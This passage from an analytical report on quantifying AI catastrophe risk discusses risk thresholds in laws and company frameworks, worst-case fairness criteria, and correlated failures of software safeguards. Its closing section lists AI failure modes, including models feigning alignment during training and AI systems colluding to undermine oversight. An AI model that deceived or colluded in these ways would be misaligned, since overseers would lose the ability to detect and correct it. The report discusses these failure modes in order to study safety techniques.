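Which outcomes the cutoff excludes also depends on how finely an analyst divides them. If an analyst split A's accident into 200 scenarios with a probability of 0.0005 each, every one would fall below the cutoff and A would seem harmless too. An AI developer who ignored every scenario below some probability could make a substantial risk disappear from the assessment in the same way, by listing enough separate routes to it.

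### Risk thresholds proposed for AI

Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommend that developers of the most capable AI systems define risk thresholds. For example, a threshold might be that a system must not raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A threshold can contain one or more pairs of likelihood and severity. If it contains several, it works like a criterion line. Regulators in other industries usually set several pairs for deaths.

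Before choosing a risk limit, a developer has to decide which harms it covers. The American space industry once had a separate limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for each of three dangers in a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). It later switched to a single limit of 10⁻⁴ for all three combined, which is roughly the sum of the old limits. A launch with a risk of 8 × 10⁻⁵ from debris and almost none from the other two would have failed under the separate limits but would pass under the single one. An AI developer faces the same choice between one limit for all catastrophes and separate limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control.

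The period a risk threshold covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit the business cycle, but they warn that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a one-year period could leave out the harm that worries people most.

The developer also needs a baseline. People already carry out cyberattacks without AI, so Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase in risk that a system causes. They would state this limit in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. But if the baseline includes rival systems, several companies could each release a dangerous model and truthfully claim to have added almost no risk, because their rivals had released one too. The total risk could then be large even though every company had met its limit.

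Copying a number from another industry would not settle the matter either, because there is no standard limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Many regulators use the same limit of about 10⁻⁶ a year for the risk to an individual, but Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the highest acceptable frequency for 1,000-death accidents ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year. For transporting dangerous substances in Britain, 10⁻⁴ is unacceptable and 10⁻⁶ is acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland, 10⁻⁹ is unacceptable and 10⁻¹¹ is acceptable. System B would be right at the British level for unacceptable risk and 100,000 times above the Swiss one. Some difference is reasonable because the limits cover different activities.

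### Why developers find them hard to use

The biggest obstacle is estimation. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates have to come mostly from models and expert judgment. Researchers understand little about why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their systems can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold intelligence about possible attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, takes a similar view in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can draw on empirical data and well-understood failure modes.

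Companies may also manipulate the estimates. A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that its risk is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a scenario among separate assessors, which would prevent any one of them from controlling the result. For a biological attack, different people could estimate the increase in risk at each of five stages: coming up with the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it.

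The drawback is that errors multiply. If the final estimate is the product of five probabilities and each is half what it should be, the result is 1/32 of what it should be. If five assessors each lowered their number by just 20 percent, the final estimate would fall by about two thirds.

General-purpose systems raise a further difficulty because people can use them in countless ways, and developers can't foresee or control every consequence. Koessler and colleagues think regulators can handle this by specifying which effects count, as courts do when they decide how far someone's responsibility goes. Regulators might include harm caused directly by users or attackers and exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. They would also have to decide how much safety to give up for benefits such as scientific advances, a question they could not answer with better estimates of risk.

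Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. They say developers should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes capability thresholds as a compromise, because developers can measure what a system can do more easily than they can estimate the resulting harm.

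Both groups expect to rely more on risk thresholds if estimation methods improve. They treat the problem as one of degree and do not claim that AI catastrophes have no probability to estimate. This gives the critic a little support. Neither group tests whether a stable failure rate exists, and estimates from expert judgment are credences, which do not require one.

### What laws and developers put in numbers

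The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring the quantities in O1. Companies that sign it agree to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each "systemic risk" they identify, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. They may give these estimates in words. The Code's examples include a risk score of "moderate" or "critical" and a table entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. The only quantitative example gives a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, with the letters X and Y in place of figures.

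The Code normally requires signatories to decide whether a risk is acceptable by using tiers defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Including risk estimates in the tiers is optional. Signatories may use another kind of criterion only if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one the Code names. So although the Code requires an estimate of probability, it sets no upper limit on it.

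The Code asks for a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in a model's abilities and attackers who get around safeguards. In aviation, a margin can be a factor applied to a failure rate. Under the Code, the company decides what margin is appropriate, and it might, for instance, introduce safeguards before a model reaches the relevant tier. The company must also judge both each risk and the overall risk to be acceptable, so it can't consider biological and cyber risks only in isolation. However, the Code has no formula for adding them up.

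Signing the Code is voluntary. The experts who led the drafting call it one way to comply with the EU's AI Act in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's web page *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces this part of the Code. They assumed that the obligations for systemic risk would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

California's SB 53 binds developers by law, but it sets numbers only for severity, not for likelihood. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of the bill that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The legislature later halved that figure to 50 but kept the same wording for likelihood.

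The law, according to AGORA's copy of the text, also lets companies set their own thresholds. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and it may not make materially false statements about following it. A company could meet these duties without estimating a probability.

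New York took a similar approach to likelihood in its RAISE Act. While still a bill, the act covered harms that were a "probable consequence" of a developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which compares the two laws. In ordinary English, "probable" is a stricter test than "foreseeable", though lawyers could disagree about how much stricter.

These laws do contain precise numbers for computing power. California's applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. Koessler and colleagues consider training compute a very imperfect sign of danger, useful only for deciding which models need a closer look. Compute is easy to measure in advance, which is probably why legislators set a number for it.

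Developers' own documents follow the same pattern. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the agreement let them express these through capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Koessler and colleagues reported that year that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published capability thresholds, but that no developer seemed to have clear limits on likelihood and severity. OpenAI called its levels "risk thresholds", although it defined them by what a model could do. The later review of OpenAI's framework, described earlier in this report, found that the framework quantified severity but not the probabilities of specific risks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and safety, rates the risk from misalignment in words.

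| | Severity | Likelihood | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Company estimates it, in numbers or words | Company estimates it, in numbers or words, with no set limit | Capability tiers, which the company defines |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable and material" | Capability thresholds, which the company defines |
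| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No probabilities for specific risks | Capability thresholds |

One reader might take "unlikely" to mean a 1 percent chance a year, and another might take it to mean one in a million. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the first reading implies 10 expected deaths a year and the second implies 0.001, a 10,000-fold difference. A company that rates its risk as "unlikely" can't be held to either reading, whereas an airplane manufacturer that calculates 10⁻⁷ per flight hour has plainly missed the target.

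AI companies also have unusual freedom to set their own limits, though Norway's petroleum regulations similarly require oil and gas operators to write their own acceptance criteria for major accidents. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, argue that the authorities should set these criteria instead. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate judges of how much AI risk is acceptable, since the harm would fall mainly on people outside the company.

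### Whether a capability threshold implies a probability

O1 is therefore mostly wrong as a description of what AI laws and companies have written down. The critic can still argue that a capability threshold implies a tolerated probability, even if nobody states it, because a developer who adds safeguards only above a certain level of capability must accept whatever risk exists below it.

Koessler and colleagues describe how a developer could explicitly link an AI system's abilities to a risk threshold. The developer first chooses the threshold, then builds a risk model that traces the steps from what the system can do to the harm that might result. Finally, the developer looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold without further safeguards.

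Suppose a company is willing to add at most 0.001 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people, which equals one expected death a year. It believes that ten groups attempt such an attack each year and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The existing risk is then about 0.001 a year. A model that doubled every group's chance of success would add another 0.001, so the company sets its capability threshold at a doubling of an attacker's chances. Testers can look for evidence of such an increase without knowing how many attackers there are.

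Here the capability threshold stands for a probability only because the company derived it from one, using an assumed number of attackers. If there are actually 40 groups, a model at the same threshold adds 0.004 to the yearly probability, four times what the company meant to accept. Safeguards that blocked three quarters of the extra help would bring the figure back to 0.001 without changing the threshold.

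According to Koessler and colleagues, companies writing capability thresholds in 2024 mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was. Such a threshold may be too strict if few people would try to misuse the model, or too lax if many would. The company accepts some risk either way, as the critic says, but the amount depends on facts about attackers and defences that the company may never have estimated. The risk can also rise after release as more people try to misuse the model, even if the threshold stays the same.

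## Worst-case criteria in fairness

Premise O3 holds that fairness has worst-case criteria of its own. The best known is minimax group fairness, under which a developer chooses the model whose largest group error is smallest. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, proposed it for classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories. If ε_k(h) is the share of group k that model h gets wrong, the rule is:

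choose h to minimise max ε_k(h), over all groups k.

Suppose a lender has 9,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B, and has to choose between two models.

| | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B | Average error | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 450 (5%) | 200 (20%) | 6.5% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 720 (8%) | 100 (10%) | 8.2% | 10% |
| Model 2, made equal | 900 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 10% | 10% |

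A lender who wants the fewest mistakes picks model 1. Under the minimax rule she picks model 2, which prevents 100 mistakes in B but causes 270 more in A. Many fairness rules instead require equal error rates across groups. She could meet such a rule by making model 2 worse for A, but this would harm another 180 people in A without helping anyone in B.

In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) criticize equal-error rules in general. A minimax model has the lowest worst-group error rate available. If another model gives every group the same error rate, that rate is also its worst, so no group can have a higher error rate under the minimax model.

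Equality isn't always wasteful, though. A clinic with a fixed number of follow-up appointments can move one from a well-served group to a badly served one. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that, except in some degenerate cases, achieving the best result for the worst-off group when capacity is fixed means giving every group the same rate of correct selections.

The minimax rule is also awkward because it gives no weight to the overall average. The lender would have to choose model 2 even if its error rate in A were 9.9 percent, which would mean 441 extra mistakes in A to prevent 100 in B. Diana and colleagues therefore offer a relaxed version, in which the lender sets a limit on every group's error rate and minimises the average error within that limit. With a limit of 15 percent, she could assign each applicant to one of the two models by a coin toss. The error rates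 would then be 6.5 percent in A and 15 percent in B, for an average of 7.35 percent. HSE's outer limit on industrial risk works in a similar way.

### A game between a learner and a regulator

With two models, the lender can compare the worst groups directly. Real developers choose from far too many models to list, so Diana and colleagues search for the best one by simulating a game between a learner and a regulator. Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the population. In every round, the learner picks the model with the lowest weighted error. The regulator then multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's error), where η is a step size, so the weight of the worst-off group grows fastest. The result is a random mixture of all the models the learner picked.

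In the lending example, B starts with 10 percent of the weight and the learner picks model 1. If η is 1, the ratio of B's weight to A's grows by about 16 percent per round. The learner switches to model 2 in the eighth round, when B's weight passes 3/13, or about 23 percent. It picks model 2 in every later round because B still has the higher error and keeps gaining weight. After 100 rounds, the mixture uses model 1 for 7 percent of applicants and model 2 for the rest. Its error rate in B is 10.7 percent and approaches 10 percent as the game continues.

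With K groups, the mixture's worst error is within ε of the best possible after ln K/(2ε²) rounds. For two groups and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds. The proof assumes the learner can always find the best model for the current weights. This is true for linear regression, but classification usually requires approximate methods, and the guarantee may then fail.

Diana and colleagues tested the algorithm on COMPAS, arrest data from Broward County, Florida, using 4,904 records to predict who would reoffend within two years. They defined groups by race and sex. The minimax model had error rates between about 29.5 and 32.5 percent. A model trained to equalise the errors did worse for every group, with rates of 38 to 39 percent. The researchers measured these errors on the same records they used for training, so the comparison measures how well each method optimised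 its goal, not how well it would predict for new people.

The researchers also looked at false positives, people whom the model wrongly expects to reoffend. The model with the fewest mistakes overall had a false positive rate of about 37 percent in its worst group. A model that predicts that nobody will reoffend reduced this rate to zero, but its overall error was 44 percent. Limiting every group's false positive rate to 5 percent gave an overall error of 39 percent. A developer can therefore easily eliminate one kind of mistake by accepting enough of the other kind. Similarly, an AI agent that refused every request would never help anyone build a weapon, but it would also refuse every harmless request.

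### Ranking the other groups

The minimax rule doesn't determine how to treat groups that aren't the worst off. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021), the developer first finds the models with the lowest worst-group error. Among those, she finds the ones with the lowest second-worst error, then the lowest third-worst, and so on, much as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then second.

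This refinement is natural but fragile, as an example adapted from the same work shows. Model X has error rates of 50, 50 and 0 percent on three groups, and model Y has error rates of 50.02, 0 and 50 percent on the same groups. The developer can use either model or randomize between them. Under the exact rule she has to choose X alone, because any use of Y raises the worst group's error rate above 50 percent.

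Now suppose that she puts the lowest possible worst error slightly too high, at 50.01 percent. An even mixture of X and Y, with errors of 50.01, 25 and 25 percent, now qualifies, and she has to prefer it because its second-worst error is much lower than X's. A misjudgment of a hundredth of a percentage point has raised the third group's error from 0 to 25 percent. For a group of 1,000 people, chance would typically move a measured rate of 50 percent by about 1.6 points. Diana and colleagues avoid the problem with a definition that tolerates small errors, but someone who applied the exact rule would need far more precise averages than most samples can provide.

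### Rawls and robust optimisation

The philosopher John Rawls argued for a "difference principle", under which a just society maximises the welfare of its worst-off group. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) apply the principle to machine learning by treating a model's accuracy as a resource to distribute. They also borrow Rawls's argument that such an arrangement is stable because minorities will consent to it and try to maintain it.

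The instability they describe comes from users leaving. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it. The developer then has less data about that accent, and the next version may be worse for the people who have it. In one simulated example, two groups started with 1,000 users each, and the model was about equally accurate for both. Random fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, and ordinary training then favoured the larger group. After 500 rounds, almost no users from the smaller group remained.

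Speech services usually don't know who belongs to which group, so they can't calculate group errors. Hashimoto and colleagues turned to distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO. Instead of minimising the average loss on the population she has, a developer minimises

max E[L(x)], for x drawn from Q, over all distributions Q in a chosen set.

Their set contains every reweighting of the actual users up to a certain distance from the real mix. If the set is large enough, it includes, for each group, a population made up only of that group. The developer can therefore protect a group without identifying it, but she needs a lower limit α on the group's share of users. A distance of (1/α − 1)² is sufficient, which is 81 for a group that makes up 10 percent of users and 9,801 for one that makes up 1 percent. Protecting very small groups therefore means preparing for populations that differ extremely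 from the real one.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) points out that such broad sets can produce overly pessimistic models, because the developer optimises for implausible populations. In the paper's method, group DRO, the developer names the groups in advance and considers only mixtures of them. The worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, so group DRO has the same goal as minimax fairness.

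The researchers tested it on three tasks in which a shortcut works for most cases. In the first, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed one on land. The second task was to identify the hair colour of celebrities, among whom blond men were rare. The third was to judge whether one sentence contradicted another, where the shortcut was to treat words like "never" as a sign of contradiction. The table gives the percentage of new cases that each network got right.

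| | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: average | Group DRO, stopped early: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 76.9 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Hair colour | 94.8 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Sentences | 82.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

### When the two rules pick the same model

Group DRO alone did little to help on the hair-colour and sentence tasks because the networks were large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly. If the average training error is zero, the error in every group is also zero, and the same model satisfies both rules. The critic used this fact earlier to argue that "never" is an average-case standard with ε set to 0. The experiment shows that a model with almost no error on the cases someone has checked can still err often on others. The hair-colour network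 was nearly perfect for every group in training but got 59 percent of its worst group wrong on new photographs.

Stopping training early kept the networks from fitting everything, so doing better on some groups meant doing worse on others, and the choice of rule began to matter. Results for the worst group improved, but average accuracy was about one to four percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

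Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) proved in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* that the two rules can also agree when a model does make mistakes. The proof requires that each person's group can be worked out from the data and that the models are flexible enough to make predictions for each group separately. If the model with the lowest average error were not the best available for group B, the developer could improve its predictions for B and leave those for A alone. That would lower the average error, which was assumed to be as low as possible already.

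If the lender could combine her two models in this way, she would use model 1 for A and model 2 for B, with error rates of 5 and 10 percent. She faces a trade-off only because she has to use the same model for both. This constraint is realistic because, as Diana and colleagues note, using protected attributes as inputs can be illegal in credit and insurance.

Singh and colleagues checked their result on 36 datasets with five types of model, and included each person's group among the inputs. On new cases, they could statistically rule out an average loss of one percentage point or more in the worst group's accuracy from using ordinary training instead of minimax training. They assumed that the training data represent the world in which people will use the model.

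*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a software toolkit for fairness, likewise reports that minimax and ordinary training are indistinguishable for sufficiently flexible models, except when groups are defined partly by the true answer that the model is meant to predict. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, with groups defined by sex and the true answer, minimax training raised accuracy for the worst group from 59.6 to 77.9 percent but lowered overall accuracy from 86.6 to 84.1 percent. The toolkit, which sets separate cutoffs for different groups, reached 80.5 percent for the worst group and 84.6 percent overall.

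Singh and colleagues' argument fails here because a model can't apply a special rule to high earners before it knows who they are. Dangerous requests to an AI agent are probably a similar exception, because the wording of a request may not reveal whether it belongs to the group that would lead to serious harm. Ordinary training could then leave a gap that worst-group training would reduce.

### A maximum of averages

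These criteria are worst-case, as the critic says, but only across groups. Sagawa and colleagues define the quantity they minimise as "a maximum over the expected loss of each group". *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) similarly describes the minimax criterion as the smallest worst-case expected loss across specified environments. Both average the loss within each group or environment before taking the maximum.

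Model 2 satisfies the minimax rule even though it makes the wrong decision about 100 people in group B, because the rule requires only that the worst group's error rate be as low as the available models allow. The agent's developer and the FAA, by contrast, apply the maximum to single actions or single failures rather than to group error rates. Neither would accept a 10 percent failure rate in the worst group just because every other design was worse.

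Dwork and colleagues' rule that similar people should receive similar treatment comes closer. But it limits differences in treatment rather than mistakes, so a lender who refused everyone would satisfy it.

A critic can try to close the gap by having an auditor split people by race and sex, then by age and town, until each group contains one person. The maximum over groups would then be a maximum over individuals. But the group averages become useless as the groups shrink. If the true error rate is 10 percent, a sample of 1,000 people typically gives an estimate within about one percentage point of it, and a sample of ten misses by about nine and a half. With a sample of one, the auditor sees only whether one decision was right or wrong. For the same reason, Diana and colleagues' bound on the gap between training and new cases depends mainly on the size of the smallest group.

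### Moving from the average to the worst case

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) connects the two standards better than drawing ever smaller groups does. It is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the maximum loss. It is also the largest average that reweighting the cases can produce if no case may count for more than 1/α times its normal weight.

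*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) applies this measure to groups. For the lender's two models, it gives the following values:

| a | Highest weight allowed for B | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The top row contains the averages and the bottom row contains the worst-group errors. A lender who lowers *a* will switch from model 1 to model 2 at about 0.43, although the formula stays the same at that point. Her two original rules are two settings of the same measure.

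*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) extends this approach by applying a broader family of measures that includes CVaR to the losses of different groups. It notes that, unlike expected values, these measures are not additive, so the risk of a whole system need not equal the sum of the risks of its parts. Criterion lines for industrial accidents had a related problem.

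CVaR can also be applied to individual cases, which brings it closer to the catastrophe standard. Suppose an agent receives a million requests and always fails on the same ten. At a = 1, CVaR is the average failure rate, 0.00001. At a = 0.001, it is the average over the worst 1,000 requests, which include the ten failures, so it is 1 percent. At a = 0.00001, it is the average over the ten failures alone, so it is 1. Someone could therefore describe the same agent as almost perfect or as certain to fail, depending on the choice of a.

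When failures are all-or-nothing like this, CVaR is less useful than it seems. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) shows that for a model without randomness, it equals

min(1, failure rate ÷ a).

An agent that fails on 20 requests in a million therefore scores 2 percent at a = 0.001, twice as much as the first agent, just as its average is twice as high. At a = 0.00001, both agents score 100 percent. CVaR ranks such agents exactly as the average does until their scores reach 100 percent, after which it no longer shows differences between them that a developer would want to know about.

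Choosing between agents at random can improve the score without preventing any failures. Suppose two agents each fail on ten requests in a million, but on different ones. If the developer sends each request to one of them at random, 20 requests fail half the time. The expected number of failures is still ten, but the CVaR at a = 0.00001 falls from 1 to 0.5. A lender might reasonably think it fairer to spread mistakes over more people. Where each failure is a catastrophe, the developer gains nothing and doubles the number of requests that can cause one.

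The measure is more useful when harms differ in size. The two systems compared in the previous section each cause 0.1 expected deaths a year, the first in single deaths and the second in rare accidents that kill 1,000. In the worst 1 percent of years, the first causes one death a year on average and the second causes ten. In the worst 0.01 percent, the figures are 1 and 1,000. A regulator who is more worried about large accidents can therefore give them more weight by lowering a, while still using an average.

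### How far this supports a difference of degree

The critic has shown that, for a fixed population with known losses, average-case and worst-case standards are two ends of one scale. Fairness researchers already work at several points along it, and people who set catastrophe targets could do the same. The fields therefore don't need different mathematics just because one takes averages and the other takes maxima.

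If losses have an upper limit, a tester with a large enough random sample can estimate the CVaR at any fixed a above zero (the mean loss over the worst fraction a of cases) as precisely as needed. The maximum loss can't be estimated this way, even though CVaR approaches it as a approaches zero. In a very large population of requests, the only one that fails may be one that nobody has sampled. The tester can rule this out only by trying every request or by proving something about how the agent works. This difference between "rarely" and "never" applies to harmless errors as much as to catastrophic ones.

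The scale also requires a population. Reweighting can multiply a case's share by at most 1/a, so a case with no share in the sampled population still has none afterwards, however small a is. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit, saying that no algorithm can control the worst group's risk if that group has almost no chance of appearing in the samples. The score is also the same whether the failures are spread across many people or all fall on one person whom every copy of a model refuses.

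O3 therefore does little to weaken the reply, which depends on R1, the premise that a rate needs a stable population of trials. Every fairness criterion here, including the minimax rule, relies on such a population.

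## One fault shared by every copy

A stable failure rate is not enough to give the chance of a catastrophe, because that chance also depends on whether failures occur independently. Suppose an AI model has probability p of failing on each run, meaning each request or task, and the runs fail independently. The chance of at least one failure in N runs is then

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single run goes well, and raising it to the power N gives the chance that all N runs do. This holds only if the runs are independent.

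Software often breaks this condition. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's faults, like the design errors in airplanes, are present from the start, and only its inputs are random. If a developer knew p for a program and the inputs arrived at random, she could use the formula safely. But she usually doesn't know p, and every copy of the program has the same p, so each clean run is evidence about p and therefore about all the other runs.

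### Two models with the same average

Suppose two AI models will each do a billion runs. The noisy model fails on each run independently with a probability of 10⁻⁹. The suspect model has a 99 percent chance of containing no fault and a 1 percent chance of containing one that makes it fail on one run in ten million. The expected number of failures is the same:

Noisy: 10⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 1

Suspect: 0.01 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ = 1

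The chance of at least one failure is very different:

Noisy: 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 63 percent

Suspect: 0.01 × [1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000,000] ≈ 1 percent

The suspect model will probably never fail, but if it has the fault, it will fail about 100 times. The two models are almost equally risky over a short period and diverge as the runs accumulate:

| Number of runs | Noisy model: chance of at least one failure | Suspect model: chance of at least one failure |
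|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| 10 million | 1% | 0.63% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 1% |
| 10 billion | Over 99.99% | 1% |

Both models are exactly at the limit of one failure per billion runs, so the limit doesn't distinguish them. Their expected numbers of failures are equal only if the operator keeps running a model after it fails. If she withdraws it after the first failure, the expected number falls to 0.63 for the noisy model and 0.01 for the suspect one.

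Testing affects them differently too. Suppose each model completes ten million runs without a failure. A model with the fault would manage this about 37 percent of the time, and a model without it always would. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the suspect model has the fault is now

(0.01 × 0.37) ÷ (0.01 × 0.37 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0037,

or about 0.4 percent, down from 1 percent. The developer learns nothing about the noisy model, whose failure rate she already knew. Its chance of failing in the next billion runs is still 63 percent.

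The improvement depends on how often the fault would cause a failure. If it did so on only one run in ten billion, ten million runs without a failure would leave the 1 percent almost unchanged.

*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) uses the standard names for the two kinds of uncertainty involved. Aleatory uncertainty is variation in the world, such as whether a fair coin will land heads on the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the coin is fair. More tosses reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. The noisy model has only aleatory uncertainty, from variation across runs, while the suspect model has some of that but mostly epistemic uncertainty about its design.

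As a result, 10⁻⁹ is not a long-run frequency for the suspect model. If its developer ran it forever, she would observe a failure rate of either zero or one in ten million. For the Alignment Research Center's function, described earlier, the reasonable estimate is also a value that the true frequency cannot take.

### The probability of perfection

Littlewood and Rushby propose that assessors state their uncertainty about a design directly, as the probability that the system is not "perfect". A perfect system will never suffer a critical failure, however long it is in use, though it may fall short of its detailed specification in harmless ways.

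The idea grew out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Either of two protection systems could shut down its reactor. The main one ran on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it had no faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, and its engineers might plausibly have claimed that its design had no faults.

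Suppose that the main system fails on one demand in 1,000 and that the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume, conservatively, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

This multiplication is valid because whether the backup's design is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If the two probabilities are known, the main system's failure on a particular demand doesn't change the probability that the backup's design is flawed.

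Multiplying two systems' overall failure rates can understate how often they fail together. Suppose that 1 percent of demands are difficult, and that each system fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each then has a failure rate of 10⁻³, and multiplying the rates gives a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁶. But even if the systems fail independently on the difficult demands, the true joint rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher.

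The assessors' beliefs about the main system and the backup can still be linked, because the same people may have misunderstood what both systems had to do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for the probability of a problem that defeats both:

C + P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect).

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and conservative value for C. That brings the total in the example to 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers then made the backup a hundred times less likely to be imperfect, the total would fall only to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, because nearly all the remaining risk would come from C.

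A large AI model is far too complicated for anyone to claim it is perfect in this sense. A small program that limits what the model can do, such as one that blocks every payment above a fixed amount, might be a better candidate. Littlewood and Rushby mention similar arrangements in airplanes and pacemakers. But a simple program can prevent only harms that someone can specify simply, and helping with a biological weapon is probably not one of them.

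### Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards

Dependence made a catastrophe less likely in the billion-run example, where one failure was enough to cause it. It makes a catastrophe more likely when several safeguards have to fail together.

Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on every output. If each version fails on one input in a million and they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻², depending on how the failures overlap. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed on the same input far more often than independence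 would predict. These versions failed on about seven inputs in 10,000 on average, so the experiment doesn't show how often much more reliable programs would fail together.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to AI safety. Some developers describe their approach as defence in depth, using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. If ten safeguards each fail with probability 0.1, the chance that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ if the failures are independent. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is 0.1, and nine of the ten add no protection.

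To see how much real techniques might overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven failure modes, which are conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- Capability: AI abilities become extreme or increase in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models begin pretending to be aligned early in their training.
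- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to undermine oversight.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Judging: it is not much easier to evaluate an answer than to produce one.
- Generalisation: a model extends what it learned in training to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes it is exposed to |
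|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer | All except cost and collusion |
| Learning from AI feedback | An AI gives the ratings, following written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | All except deception; cost is unclear |
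| Representation engineering | Developers alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Deception and generalisation |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains them on the combined result | Cost and generalisation |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |

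The three techniques that are easiest to add to current models (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share five failure modes. Six of the seven techniques are exposed to dangerous generalisation.

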